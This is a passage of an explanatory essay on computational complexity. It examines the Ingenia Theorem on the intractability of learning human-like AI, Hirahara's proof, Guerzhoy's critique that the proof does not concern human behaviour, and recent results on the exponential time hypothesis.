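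The proof turns each such puzzle into a distribution of labelled strings. The label y is a random bit, which is treated as a secret. A secret-sharing scheme splits it into shares and gives each person a set of them, so that any group that can open the safe can work out the secret from its shares, while any other group learns nothing about it. If opening the safe required both Ben and Cleo, for example, Ben could receive a random bit, and Cleo could receive the same bit when the secret is 0 and the opposite bit when it is 1. Each bit is random on its own, but Ben and Cleo can recover the secret by checking whether their bits match.

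The string x contains everyone's shares in disguise. Each person has a key, a random string of λ bits that stays the same across samples. To disguise a one-bit share, Hirahara's procedure draws a fresh random string z as long as the key, counts the positions where both have a 1, and flips the share if the count is odd. With the key 1011 and z = 0110, there is one such position, so the procedure flips the share. The string x includes z and the disguised share but not the key. A program therefore needs Ben's key to read Ben's share, and a random key can almost never be compressed.

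The length of a program now limits the size of the group whose shares it can read. If each key has 1,000 bits, a program that stores Ben's and Cleo's keys takes a little over 2,000 bits and predicts every label. A program with room for only one key predicts barely better than a coin flip. To determine whether k bits are enough, the solver therefore has to determine whether a small group can open the safe. Much of Hirahara's proof shows that a short program cannot avoid this limit by storing partial information about many keys.

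The solver in Hirahara's theorem receives the full design of the procedure that generates the samples, including the keys. The problem is still hard because the solver must work out which few keys are enough. In van Rooij and colleagues' version, the solver can only draw samples, so it has less information.

Formally, the problem is NP-hard "under randomized polynomial-time one-query reductions". This means that, for any problem in NP, a fast randomized procedure can turn each instance into one instance of Perfect-vs-Chance that very probably has the same answer. It needs randomness to produce the keys, and it can fail if the keys happen to be compressible.

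Hirahara's theorem does not rest on any unproved assumption, but concluding that an NP-hard problem is intractable requires the usual assumption that randomised procedures cannot solve all of NP in polynomial time. Complexity theorists write this assumption as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that such procedures can solve in polynomial time.

### From a fast learner to a fast solver

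Suppose that some polynomial-time method, M, solves AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to build a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance. They treat each string x as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and they set the memory limit K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours, and in Hirahara's instances exactly one of them is right for each x, so chance is 1/2. The solver then does the following:

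1. Run M many times on newly drawn samples and keep the program that each run produces.
2. Test every program on further samples that M has not seen.
3. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats 50 per cent, and "chance" otherwise.

Suppose M succeeds in only one run out of a hundred, where success means producing a program that is right at least 55 per cent of the time. The probability that r runs all fail is 0.99ʳ, which is just under one per cent when r = 460.

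The solver must also distinguish a true score of 55 per cent from one of 50 per cent, so it sets the pass mark halfway, at 52.5 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the probability that a program's observed score in m independent tests exceeds its true score by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). The same limit applies to falling short by t or more. With t = 0.025, about 3,700 tests bring the risk of misjudging one program below one per cent.

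However, the solver picks the best of 460 programs, which gives luck more opportunities. If 460 pure guessers each took a test of 100 questions, the top score would probably be around 65 per cent. To keep the total risk below one per cent, the solver needs

460 × e^(−2m × 0.025²) ≤ 0.01,

which gives m ≈ 8,600. The same 8,600 test samples will do for all the programs, as long as M has not used them.

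In the perfect case, some program of at most k bits predicts every label, so M must be able to find a reasonably good one. At least one of the 460 runs succeeds with a probability of more than 99 per cent. The program from a successful run then has about a one in 47,000 chance of falling below the pass mark. The solver therefore answers "perfect", with a total risk of error under one per cent.

In the chance case, M cannot produce a good program because no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin flip. Whatever the 460 runs return, there is at most about a one per cent probability that any of the programs reaches the pass mark, so the solver almost always answers "chance". M might never finish on such data, but the solver can stop each run after the time M would normally need.

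The solver is fast only if the programs it tests are fast, so the proof uses the assumption that every candidate program runs in polynomial time.

The solver's work also stays polynomial when M gets worse as n grows, provided that M's success rate and margin over chance remain non-negligible. If both are 1/n, the solver needs 460 runs and about 215,000 test samples at n = 100, and about 4,600 runs and 26 million test samples at n = 1,000. Both counts grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

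The critical step is the first, where M receives samples of disguised shares and secret bits that have nothing to do with anyone's behaviour. If M worked only on data from people, it might return 460 useless programs in the perfect case, and the solver would wrongly answer "chance". The proof therefore needs the condition in the appendix that M succeeds on any distribution. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work for this version of AI-by-Learning but denies that this version is about human behaviour.

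### The exact statement

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem and state it as "AI-by-Learning is intractable". With its conditions written out, it amounts to this:

Each learning problem here consists of a size limit K and a distribution that a fast procedure can sample, where some fast program of at most K bits predicts perfectly. A method solves the problem if it finds, with non-negligible probability, a program of at most K bits that beats chance by a non-negligible margin. If NP ⊄ BPP, no randomised polynomial-time method solves every such problem.

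The proof is by contradiction, but it assumes that NP ⊄ BPP, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. A fast universal learner would show that this assumption is false.

The reduction would also work for a learner on a quantum computer, but the proof would then have to assume that quantum computers cannot solve all of NP in polynomial time. This assumption is also widely believed but unproved.

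The theorem implies that every fast method fails on some distribution, but that distribution may be different for each method.

### How much depends on the memory limit

The limit K matters more in this proof than its description as Dr. Ingenia's available memory suggests. Hirahara remarks that a rule that predicts the labels in these instances is easy to find if it may be long. The label always depends on whether a fixed selection of the bits in x contains an odd or an even number of 1s, so each sample gives one equation about which bits belong to the selection. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds a selection that fits all the samples. This works even in the chance case, because all the people together can open the safe. A perfect program therefore exists there too, but it is longer than k bits. It is NP-hard to decide whether a short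 program would do.

Writing down a selection takes one bit for each bit of x, so a program of slightly more than n bits is always enough. Hirahara's instances can therefore be hard only if K is smaller than that, which limits the whole program to about the length of a single situation's description. If each situation were a page of 2,000 characters, the program would have to fit into about two kilobytes. Real models are far larger. Van Rooij and colleagues mention neural networks with tens of millions of parameters, and they let Dr. Ingenia buy more memory. If she bought enough to raise K well above n, she could solve all of these instances by Gaussian elimination.

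The Ingenia Theorem is still true as stated, because a method for AI-by-Learning has to work for every K, including small ones. But the proof gives no reason to think the problem stays hard when memory is plentiful, as it is for AI companies.

Hirahara's result holds even if the learner may use programs longer than k by a certain factor, because in his chance case those programs also do no better than a coin flip. The factor grows without limit as n increases, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) have since proved a much stronger result of this kind for a related problem, in which a group has to satisfy a collection of rules. For that problem, it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest group within a factor that is close to the largest possible under a standard assumption.

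In what learning theorists call improper learning, the learner may return any program that runs in polynomial time, even if it is much longer than the shortest one. As Hirahara notes, Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions imply that improper learning is hard. Suppose that x is a message and y is one bit of its encryption under a fixed secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts y perfectly. But if a fast method could find a fast program of any length that predicted y noticeably better than chance, it would break the cipher. Assuming that secure ciphers exist, one can therefore prove a version of the Ingenia Theorem that holds however much memory Dr. Ingenia has.

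The existence of secure ciphers is a stronger assumption than NP ⊄ BPP, because secure ciphers require problems that are hard on typical instances, whereas NP ⊄ BPP requires only that some instances are hard. The difference matters because Hirahara and Nanashima showed in 2021 that if NP problems are easy on average, improper learning is feasible for every distribution that a small circuit can sample. Nobody has ruled out that NP problems are easy on average but hard in the worst case. Hirahara calculates that his theorem would rule this out if the factor by which programs may exceed k could be raised to 1.01n.

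Few cryptographers think we live in such a world, since no cipher of this kind would be secure in it. So there is very likely no fast method that can learn from every distribution, even with ample memory. The best reason to believe this is that ciphers appear to be secure, but the 2024 proof uses a different one.

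## Whether the theorem is about human behaviour

Guerzhoy argues that the 2024 proof does not show that learning from the distribution of human behaviour is intractable. Few complexity theorists would dispute that no fast method can learn from every distribution, but a method that copies people only has to learn from this one. Guerzhoy posted his critique as a preprint in November 2024. It was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper.

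### Two meanings of D

The objection concerns what the symbol D stands for. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, D describes the behaviours that "humans may display" in different situations. In the proof, they take "an arbitrary instance" of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its distribution to the learning method in place of human data, so D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy concludes that they have proved that some functions of this kind are unlearnable under standard assumptions, but not that human behaviour is unlearnable.

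Every fast method fails on some distribution, but that distribution may differ from one method to the next, so it does not follow that every fast method fails on the distribution of human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that D means the same thing throughout, because their appendix requires success on every distribution. The proof is then valid, but the name "AI-by-Learning" is misleading. A method that copied people perfectly and failed on everything else would satisfy any engineer who wanted a human-like program, but it would not solve the formal problem.

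The requirement that a learner succeed under all distributions is conventional. It comes from Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, which is still the standard one. Positive results under this definition are strong because a method that satisfies it will work on any distribution, but negative results are weak because a method can fail on the basis of a single strange distribution.

Restricting the distributions a learner must handle can make a task much easier. In *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues construct a task that takes exponentially many examples if the learner must handle every distribution, but only polynomially many if it must handle just those that a fast procedure can sample. The Ingenia Theorem holds even with this restriction. But the problem could still be easy if it were restricted further, to distributions that people might produce, and the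 proof does not cover that case.

### Putting pictures in place of people

Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour and checking whether the proof still holds. One replacement is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels such as "goldfish" or "school bus". The situation is now a photograph and the behaviour is its label. The rest of the argument stays the same, so it should follow that no feasible method can learn to label these photographs even slightly better than chance.

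With the 1,000 categories researchers usually use, a random guess is right 0.1 per cent of the time. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented a neural network that chose the right label more than 60 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues cite this network as an example of how large AI models can be.

In Guerzhoy's other replacement, which is simpler still, the task is to say whether a picture is brighter than 128, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A learner that measures average brightness only has to find the cut-off, and it can choose any value between the brightest picture labelled "no" and the darkest one labelled "yes". After 1,000 random examples, it will misjudge fewer than one new picture in 500 on average. But the same proof shows that the formal version, "Brightness-by-Learning", is intractable if we again require success regardless of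 the distribution.

The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so it gives the same result for the task of telling bright pictures from dark ones. Nobody would conclude that computers cannot learn that task. Human behaviour is surely more complicated than brightness, but a proof that relies on this difference has to use it as a premise.

### Easy instances of hard problems

Guerzhoy compares the situation with satisfiability, the general problem that includes 3-SAT. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but the version in which every clause of the formula has only two parts, called 2-SAT, is easy.

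Suppose a host wants Ada or Ben at dinner, will not have Ben without Cleo, and cannot have Ada and Cleo together. Each condition involves two people, so deciding about one often settles the other. If Ada comes, Cleo has to stay away, so Ben does too, and all three conditions hold. If inviting Ada had led to a contradiction, the host would have tried leaving her out. If that had also failed, no guest list would work. With more guests, the host can proceed the same way without revisiting any choice that caused no contradiction, so the procedure is fast even for thousands of people. When conditions involve three people, ruling out one guest may still leave a choice between two others, and these choices multiply.

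The host therefore cannot work out whether this dinner is hard to plan just from knowing that satisfiability is NP-hard. Likewise, an engineer cannot work out from the Ingenia Theorem alone whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Machine learning already had a hardness result of this kind. In a paper published in 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered a neural network with only three units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving each a certain weight, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Two units read the data and the third combines their outputs. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights makes the network label a given set of examples correctly. (NP-complete means NP-hard and also in NP.)

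Engineers have since trained networks with many billions of weights. The theorem is still true, but *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) points out that it concerns the worst case and does not imply that the training problems met in practice are hard. Engineers also solve a different problem. They tolerate some errors, use far more units than the minimum, and replace the all-or-nothing units with ones whose output changes gradually, so that a training method can improve the weights in small steps. Blum and Rivest themselves described a case where one network is hard to train but switching to a more powerful one makes training easier.

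Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar write that later advances "mitigated, rather than eliminated" such barriers. Large networks turned out to be trainable despite the 1992 result. But this doesn't show that human behaviour is an easy case, because engineers may have succeeded only on problems that happened to suit their methods.

### The claim of a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a "reliable" lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because of the concessions they make to Dr. Ingenia. Guerzhoy rejects this inference. The concessions make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but she must also cope with every distribution, which makes it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues do not show that the concessions outweigh this added difficulty.

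The brightness example shows that a formal problem can be intractable even when the real task is trivial. Brightness-by-Learning remains intractable even if the engineer has perfect data, can use any method and needs to beat chance by only a tiny margin. The difficulty of the formal problem is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Similarly, nobody can carry an arbitrary load up the stairs, however well rested they are, but a tired person can still carry up the shopping.

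### Defining human behaviour

Guerzhoy also asks whether someone could repair the proof. The obvious repair is to replace "every distribution" with "every distribution that could describe human behaviour" and show that learning is still intractable. That requires a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. He finds the same obstacle in many sceptical arguments about language models. Even the arguments he can state precisely are far from proven, usually because cognitive science isn't developed enough or because worst-case results don't cover typical cases.

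It would be much too broad to define human behaviour, following the tractable cognition thesis, as anything that a fast program can generate, because fast programs also generate brightness labels and encrypted messages.

At the other extreme, one could include only the actual distribution of human behaviour, which makes the formal problem trivially easy. Given computationalism and the tractable cognition thesis, a fast program for human behaviour exists. A "learning method" that ignores its data and prints this program runs in polynomial time and succeeds whenever the memory limit K is large enough. Nobody knows how to write this method, but a problem counts as tractable as long as a fast method exists.

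If such a program exists, no proof of this kind can show that a single fixed distribution is intractable to learn. A repaired proof would need a family of possible human distributions varied enough that no one program suits them all, and a reason to think that engineers must be ready for any of them. Finding one unknown program may be extremely hard in practice, but worst-case complexity theory doesn't measure that difficulty.

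### Looking for a hard part

Another possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that is intractable to learn and argue that the whole must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy objects that such a part is difficult to define without building the hardness into the definition.

Suppose people answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question at random, saying yes half the time whatever the question is. Suppose also that a cipher with a secret key turns each question into a single bit, and we keep only the answers that match the bit. Every remaining question-and-answer pair is real human behaviour, but if the cipher is secure, no fast method can learn to predict the answers noticeably better than a coin flip. The difficulty comes entirely from the selection, because in the complete records people give both answers to such questions, so a program that always says yes never gives an answer that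 a person wouldn't.

More natural parts of human behaviour, such as chess games or conversations about illness, avoid this problem, but nobody has proved that learning them is intractable.

Even a natural hard part would not be enough for AI-by-Learning as van Rooij and colleagues define it, because they set the bar so low. Suppose a program can recognise a fraction p of all situations and behaves like a human in them, while it guesses in the rest. If a guess succeeds with probability c, the program's score is

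p + (1 − p)c = c + p(1 − c),

so it beats chance by p(1 − c). If p is one per cent and c is close to zero, the margin is almost one per cent. The program succeeds as long as p stays non-negligible as situations become more complex and c does not come too close to 1.

Human behaviour is therefore intractable under the definition only if almost all of it is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues chose a low bar for success to make their theorem stronger, and it does make a result about all methods and all distributions look more impressive. For any particular distribution, however, it makes intractability harder to prove, because one easy part of the behaviour is enough for success.

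### Allowing for inductive bias

A proof that a particular AI system cannot learn human behaviour would also have to take account of that system's inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems do not remove this requirement. They show that no method is best for all problems, but one method can still be better than the others for a particular problem, a distinction that Grigoryan (2026) warns is often missed in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*.

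The theorems average over every possible rule, and nearly all of those have no pattern. The strings in Hirahara's proof do have a pattern, but it is unlike anything we know about people, because changing a single relevant bit reverses the prediction. A typing error in a page of text usually doesn't change how people respond to the page, though a missing "not" can. A method that relies on similar situations leading to similar behaviour will therefore do far better on people than on Hirahara's strings.

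Guerzhoy cites evidence that the usual training method biases neural networks towards learning simple functions before more complex ones. A proof about neural networks would have to show that this order is wrong for human behaviour. It might be wrong, because a network's bias could suit the surface features of written language while the network still picks up the wrong patterns in how people make decisions. But the 2024 proof treats all methods alike, so it cannot show whether a particular network's bias suits human behaviour.

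### Hash functions and secret keys

The strongest defence of the theorem is that people can produce the hard distributions. A defender could start from van Rooij and colleagues' remark that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If some computations are infeasible to learn from examples, then so is some human behaviour.

Hash functions are a good candidate. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of digits. It is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a given string of digits. SHA-256, for example, takes 64 rounds of simple operations. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one round with pencil and paper in 16 minutes and 45 seconds. At that speed, a person could hash a short message by hand in about 18 hours.

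People learn to compute SHA-256 by reading the instructions, which are a product of human behaviour. Learning it from pairs of messages and hashes alone would very likely be infeasible, but Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with SHA-256 built in. A program that imitates a person computing a hash only has to compute it too, and doesn't have to run the function backwards, because people can't do that either.

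In one situation, a person seems to recover a text from its hash. Suppose Anna writes down a prediction about a football match, adds a long random number, and publishes only the hash of the full text. After the match she reveals the text, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash. A program that took over from Anna just before she revealed the text would have to find it from the hash, which is infeasible. Another person taking over at that point would fail too. A program that made its own prediction from the start would not have this problem.

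Secret keys are a better defence. In *Learning to Impersonate* (Naor and Rothblum, 2006), Alice and Bob share a secret, and Eve, who does not know it, watches them and then tries to pass as Bob. For example, Alice could send a random number each time, and Bob could reply with a value computed from that number and the secret. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs), Alice and Bob can be safe from any Eve limited to polynomial time.

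Bob could do his calculations by hand, so there could be a person whom no fast method can learn to copy by observation. If D describes only Bob, and he spends nearly all his time answering Alice's challenges, then AI-by-Learning is intractable for a family of possible people, one for each possible secret. This result is about copying people, and it doesn't depend on a small memory limit.

The theorem is much weaker as a result about human-like behaviour in general. Eve cannot pass as Bob, but she can pick her own secret and answer challenges just as a person would. Very few people spend their lives answering such challenges. By the calculation above, Bob would also become an easy case if he spent a non-negligible share of his time on something a program could learn to imitate.

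The comparison with Bob also shows that NP-hardness has little to do with copying people. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima study a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard even on average but one-way functions do not exist. They construct learning methods for this world, including one that needs no advance knowledge of the distribution to learn the kind of changing behaviour Naor and Rothblum studied. Eve could typically learn to impersonate Bob there, although the Ingenia Theorem would still hold. Few cryptographers believe we live in such a world, but Bob's protection depends on the existence of one-way functions, which the 2024 proof does not assume.

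A learner can also still learn from data that contain hashes or encrypted messages. Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that machine learning models use probability to handle complexity. For example, a model that cannot compute the hash at the end of a document could treat the hash's digits as random and still predict the words before it. The digits it produces would be wrong, but they would look right to anyone who did not check them. These errors would hardly affect the model's score if few situations call for a hash.

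### Domain generality and the 2026 restatement

Van Rooij and colleagues stress that human intelligence is domain-general, or "able to incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". This does not imply that a method for copying people must cope with arbitrary distributions, because a person who plays chess, calms an angry opponent and writes a novel still produces one distribution, however broad.

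People can also adopt new rules. If a friend asks you to say yes only to questions with an odd number of vowels, you can do it. But the request is part of the situation, so a program that imitates you receives it too. Without being told the rule, people are poor at learning arbitrary ones. Someone shown Hirahara's disguised strings would probably predict the labels no better than a coin flip, and a human-like program should do no better.

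In a June 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence, but they concede that AI systems may still mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks.

This concession makes the theorem more plausible as a claim about people, but it conflicts with the formal definition. Suppose a program can mimic people ordering food, which makes up one per cent of the situations in D. If the program is right in nine out of ten of these situations and guesses in all the others in D, it beats chance by almost 0.9 percentage points when chance is close to zero. That is enough to succeed at AI-by-Learning for the whole of D. To avoid this, van Rooij and Guest would have to require a program to be human-like in every domain,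 or in most of them. That would be closer to what people mean by human-like AI, but it would require a new definition, and the proof would still need a premise about human behaviour.

In the 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues also argue against building a human-like program piece by piece. They reason that if engineers could feasibly model each human capacity and then combine the models, they would have a feasible way to model all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. This reasoning is valid only if the theorem applies to human cognition. If it applies only to arbitrary distributions, engineers may be able to build the pieces and combine them.

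### Whether human behaviour is learnable

The theorem implies that, if NP ⊄ BPP, no feasible method can learn everything a computer can do, in van Rooij and colleagues' sense of "learn". This undermines the argument that machine learning is bound to reproduce human behaviour because it can feasibly learn anything a computer can do, given enough examples. Anyone who expects machine learning to reproduce human behaviour has to give some reason to think that human behaviour is among the things it can learn.

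Guerzhoy finds a gap in the proof but does not show that replicating human behaviour is tractable, so the proof's conclusion may still be true. ImageNet and the brightness task show that some distributions are easy to learn, but they are much simpler than the whole of human behaviour. What people do may depend on memories and private thoughts that are infeasible to work out from the outside, rather like Bob's secret. Nobody has proved this or ruled it out.

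A proof that human behaviour is learnable would face the same obstacle as the proof that it isn't, because both need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone proves that the system is truly human-level, or even that such a system is possible.

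## What intractability would imply for building human-like AI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from their theorem that building human-like AI would take astronomical resources, that nobody can call it inevitable, and that building it piece by piece would not help. Even if someone repaired the proof and showed that human behaviour is intractable to learn, all of these conclusions would need further premises.

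### Astronomical resources

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may be feasible for very simple situations, but write that scaling up to real-world ones "will necessarily consume an astronomical amount of resources", including time and samples. A hardness theorem can't support this, because it gives no figure for situations of any particular length. It implies only that no fixed power of n, the situation's length in bits, bounds a method's running time for every n. A method that took n² steps for situations of up to a trillion bits and 2ⁿ steps for longer ones would count as intractable, but its exponential growth would never matter in practice. Any actual AI system accepts situations only up to some fixed length, and the theorem doesn't establish how much time or how many samples are needed at that length.

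The number of steps a method needs can also grow faster than every polynomial and still be manageable at realistic input sizes. For example, a method that needs n raised to the power log₂(log₂ n) steps is intractable, because the exponent keeps rising with n. But at n = 65,536, which is about four pages of text, the exponent is only 4, and the method takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps. A supercomputer that runs 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in 18 seconds. For the same input, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take a number of steps with almost 20,000 digits.

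The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, but this does not show that the resources needed to learn to converse must grow exponentially too. At 150 words a minute and with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10⁶⁴⁵ possible strings of words for a one-minute conversation and more than 10⁶⁴⁵⁰ for a ten-minute one. A learner does not have to encounter all of them, just as the pamphlet in Levesque's Summation Room works for lists of numbers that nobody has ever added up.

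The claim about samples is weaker still. Guerzhoy reads van Rooij and colleagues as implicitly treating language models like n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting which words followed the same few words before. Such a model does need an exponential amount of data, because it has to see each sequence separately. Learning in general does not. Suppose each situation has one right answer and some program of at most K bits always gives it. A program that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits m random examples with a probability of at most e^(−εm), and there are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs to consider. The chance that any bad program fits all the examples is therefore below one per cent once

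m ≥ ((K + 1) ln 2 + ln 100) / ε.

For programs of up to a gigabyte and an error rate of 10 per cent, this comes to about 55 billion examples. That is a lot of data, but the number grows only in proportion to K and does not depend on n. If learning is intractable here, the reason must be the time it takes to find a program that fits the examples.

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that AI systems will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve. This is true of almost any imperfect program. With n = 100, a program that errs in one situation out of a million is still wrong in about 10²⁴ situations. How much these errors matter to someone using the program depends on how often those situations come up.

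### The end of the exponential time hypothesis

Until October 2026, a defender of the claim about astronomical resources could have appealed to the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, where n is now the number of variables in the formula. The main evidence was that people had long tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Beame (2024) wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms for NP-complete problems were still exponential in the worst case and barely better than brute force. He thought it reasonable to conjecture that the problems really were that hard.

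Even if the hypothesis had been true, it would have given a weaker bound for learning than one might expect, because a reduction can make the problem longer. If a reduction turns a formula with v variables into a learning problem whose situations are v⁵ bits long, the hypothesis implies that learning takes about 2^(cv) steps, where v is the fifth root of the situation's length. For a page of 16,000 bits, v is about 7, so even with c = 1 the bound is only 2⁷, or 128 steps. The bound eventually outgrows every polynomial, but it doesn't show that learning is impractical for situations the length of a page.

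OpenAI's refutation removed this support altogether. Its algorithm solves 3-SAT in roughly

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis. It falls very slowly, though. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be 0.97n for a million variables and still 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Both companies' algorithms can also count a formula's solutions, and both results have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

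Neither result makes actual formulas easier to solve. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own choices of parameters, that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions simply tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That includes every formula that fits into any computer's memory. In practice, engineers use conflict-driven clause learning, which tries out values and records a new rule whenever it reaches a contradiction. It handles many large industrial formulas well, although it takes exponential time on some others. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat clause learning. So what is proved about growth can change completely without changing what engineers can do, and the reverse is also possible.

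The refutation does not affect the Ingenia Theorem, whose proof never used the hypothesis. 3-SAT is still NP-hard, P versus NP is still open, and AI-by-Learning is still intractable if NP ⊄ BPP. NP-hardness is no longer a reason to expect a problem to take exponential time, but AI-by-Learning may still do so. As Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, the consequences that people derived from the hypothesis may be true even though the hypothesis is false.

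The new algorithm does not help with every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables. One example is Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. The best known algorithms for it take about 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers. Suppose a list of 1,000 numbers became a formula with a million variables, and the new algorithm took only 2^(v/100) steps for a formula with v variables. It would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2⁵⁰⁰ for the old method. Getting below exponential time for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT with an exponent that grows more slowly than every root of v, which OpenAI's result does not come close to doing.

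### Inevitability

Van Rooij and colleagues direct much of their argument against companies that describe human-level AI as inevitable. They treat building such a system as a search through a space of possible programs. They argue that anyone who says the search is bound to succeed must have a tractable procedure that provably finds the program if it exists. The theorem rules out such a procedure, so it contradicts the claim of inevitability.

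The premise that a confident prediction requires a procedure of this kind is weak. Drawing up a school timetable is NP-hard in general, because teachers, rooms and classes can clash in complicated ways. A head teacher can still be sure in May that the school will have a timetable in September. The school needs a timetable only for its own staff and pupils, not a method that works for every school, and if a few lessons clash, someone can move them. Similarly, an engineer who wants to copy people has to succeed only with the people who actually exist, even if the theorem covers a large family of possible human populations.

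A more recent example comes from mathematics, where finding a proof of a given maximum length is also a hard search problem, and a fast method that always succeeded would imply P = NP. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released manuscripts in October 2026 that solved 372 major open problems, although its AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. It would have been right to predict that AI would soon settle some famous conjectures, even without a procedure guaranteed to work, but probably wrong to call the solution of a particular problem on OpenAI's list inevitable.

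Fortnow goes further and says that we are running out of real-world problems that would need P = NP. In 2022 he argued that the world was heading for "Optiland", his name for a place with the benefits of P = NP but with cryptography intact. He now asks in Computational Complexity what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

A tractable procedure would not make human-like AI inevitable either. The procedure might take n²⁰⁰ steps, nobody might discover it, or governments might forbid its use. Whether a forecast of human-like AI is reasonable depends on evidence about this particular task, such as how quickly errors fall as engineers add data and computing power.

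Van Rooij and colleagues are nevertheless right that nobody has proved human-like AI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. The fact that a human-like program is possible in principle does not mean anyone will build one. But this conclusion follows from the lack of an argument for inevitability and does not need the Ingenia Theorem. It is also much weaker than their forecast that no human-like system will appear within the next few decades.

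### Building the parts separately

An engineer might hope to avoid the problem by modelling language, perception, reasoning and other capacities one at a time. Van Rooij and colleagues reply with a proof by contradiction, which has the following steps:

1. Suppose engineers can tractably build an approximate model of each capacity.
2. Suppose they can also tractably combine these models into a model of all human cognition.
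3. Together, the two steps form a tractable procedure for modelling all human cognition.
4. The Ingenia Theorem says that no such procedure exists.
5. Therefore at least one of the two suppositions is false.

The conclusion does not establish which supposition is false. Engineers might be able to build every part but not combine them, and building the parts would still be a remarkable achievement. To exclude this possibility, van Rooij and colleagues add that capacities such as language and reasoning are already domain-general and can deal with an unlimited range of situations, so modelling even one of them is intractable. But an unlimited range of situations does not make a task hard to learn, since addition is easy to learn and works for infinitely many numbers.

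Under the formal definition of AI-by-Learning, combining the parts is hardly an obstacle, because one good part plus guessing is enough for success. So if the theorem holds for people, engineers cannot feasibly model any capacity that covers a noticeable share of situations and is easy to recognise when it comes up. This makes the argument stronger than van Rooij and colleagues' version, but also much harder to believe, since it would rule out a human-like program for small talk.

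If the definition were stricter and required human-like behaviour in most domains, combining the parts would matter again, but the third step would face another difficulty. The theorem concerns engineers who see only situations and behaviours, whereas engineers who build separate parts may also have data on what happens in between. For example, a cipher might scramble a message in ten rounds. Each round replaces short groups of bits using a public table, mixes the results in a publicly known way and then flips some of the bits according to a secret key. Anyone who sees a message just before and just after a round can carry out the public steps and compare the result with the round's output to find that round's key. With such a pair for every round, they can reconstruct the whole cipher, but someone who sees only the original messages and the final results cannot do so if the cipher is secure.

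So learning the parts and combining them may be easy even when learning the whole from its inputs and outputs is intractable, because the two learners have different data. Guerzhoy makes the related point that when people work through an algorithm with pen and paper, learning may become easier if the training data include their intermediate steps. A transcript of a pupil explaining each line of a calculation records such steps, and some measurements of brain activity may too. Nobody knows whether these records reveal enough of human thinking to make the whole learnable, but the argument against building the parts separately does not address them.

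### Human-like and human-level

The formal definition used by van Rooij and colleagues covers only human-like behaviour, since a program succeeds when it does something that people may do in the situation. Yet they say they prove that creating systems with "human(-like or -level) cognition" is intractable.

A program can perform well and fail the definition, or meet the definition and perform badly. A person asked to multiply two fifty-digit numbers in five seconds will probably laugh or say that they can't. A program that prints the correct product performs far above human level, but it fails the definition because no human could have given that answer. A program that answers every difficult question with "I don't know" meets the definition because some person might do the same, but it is useless as an expert.

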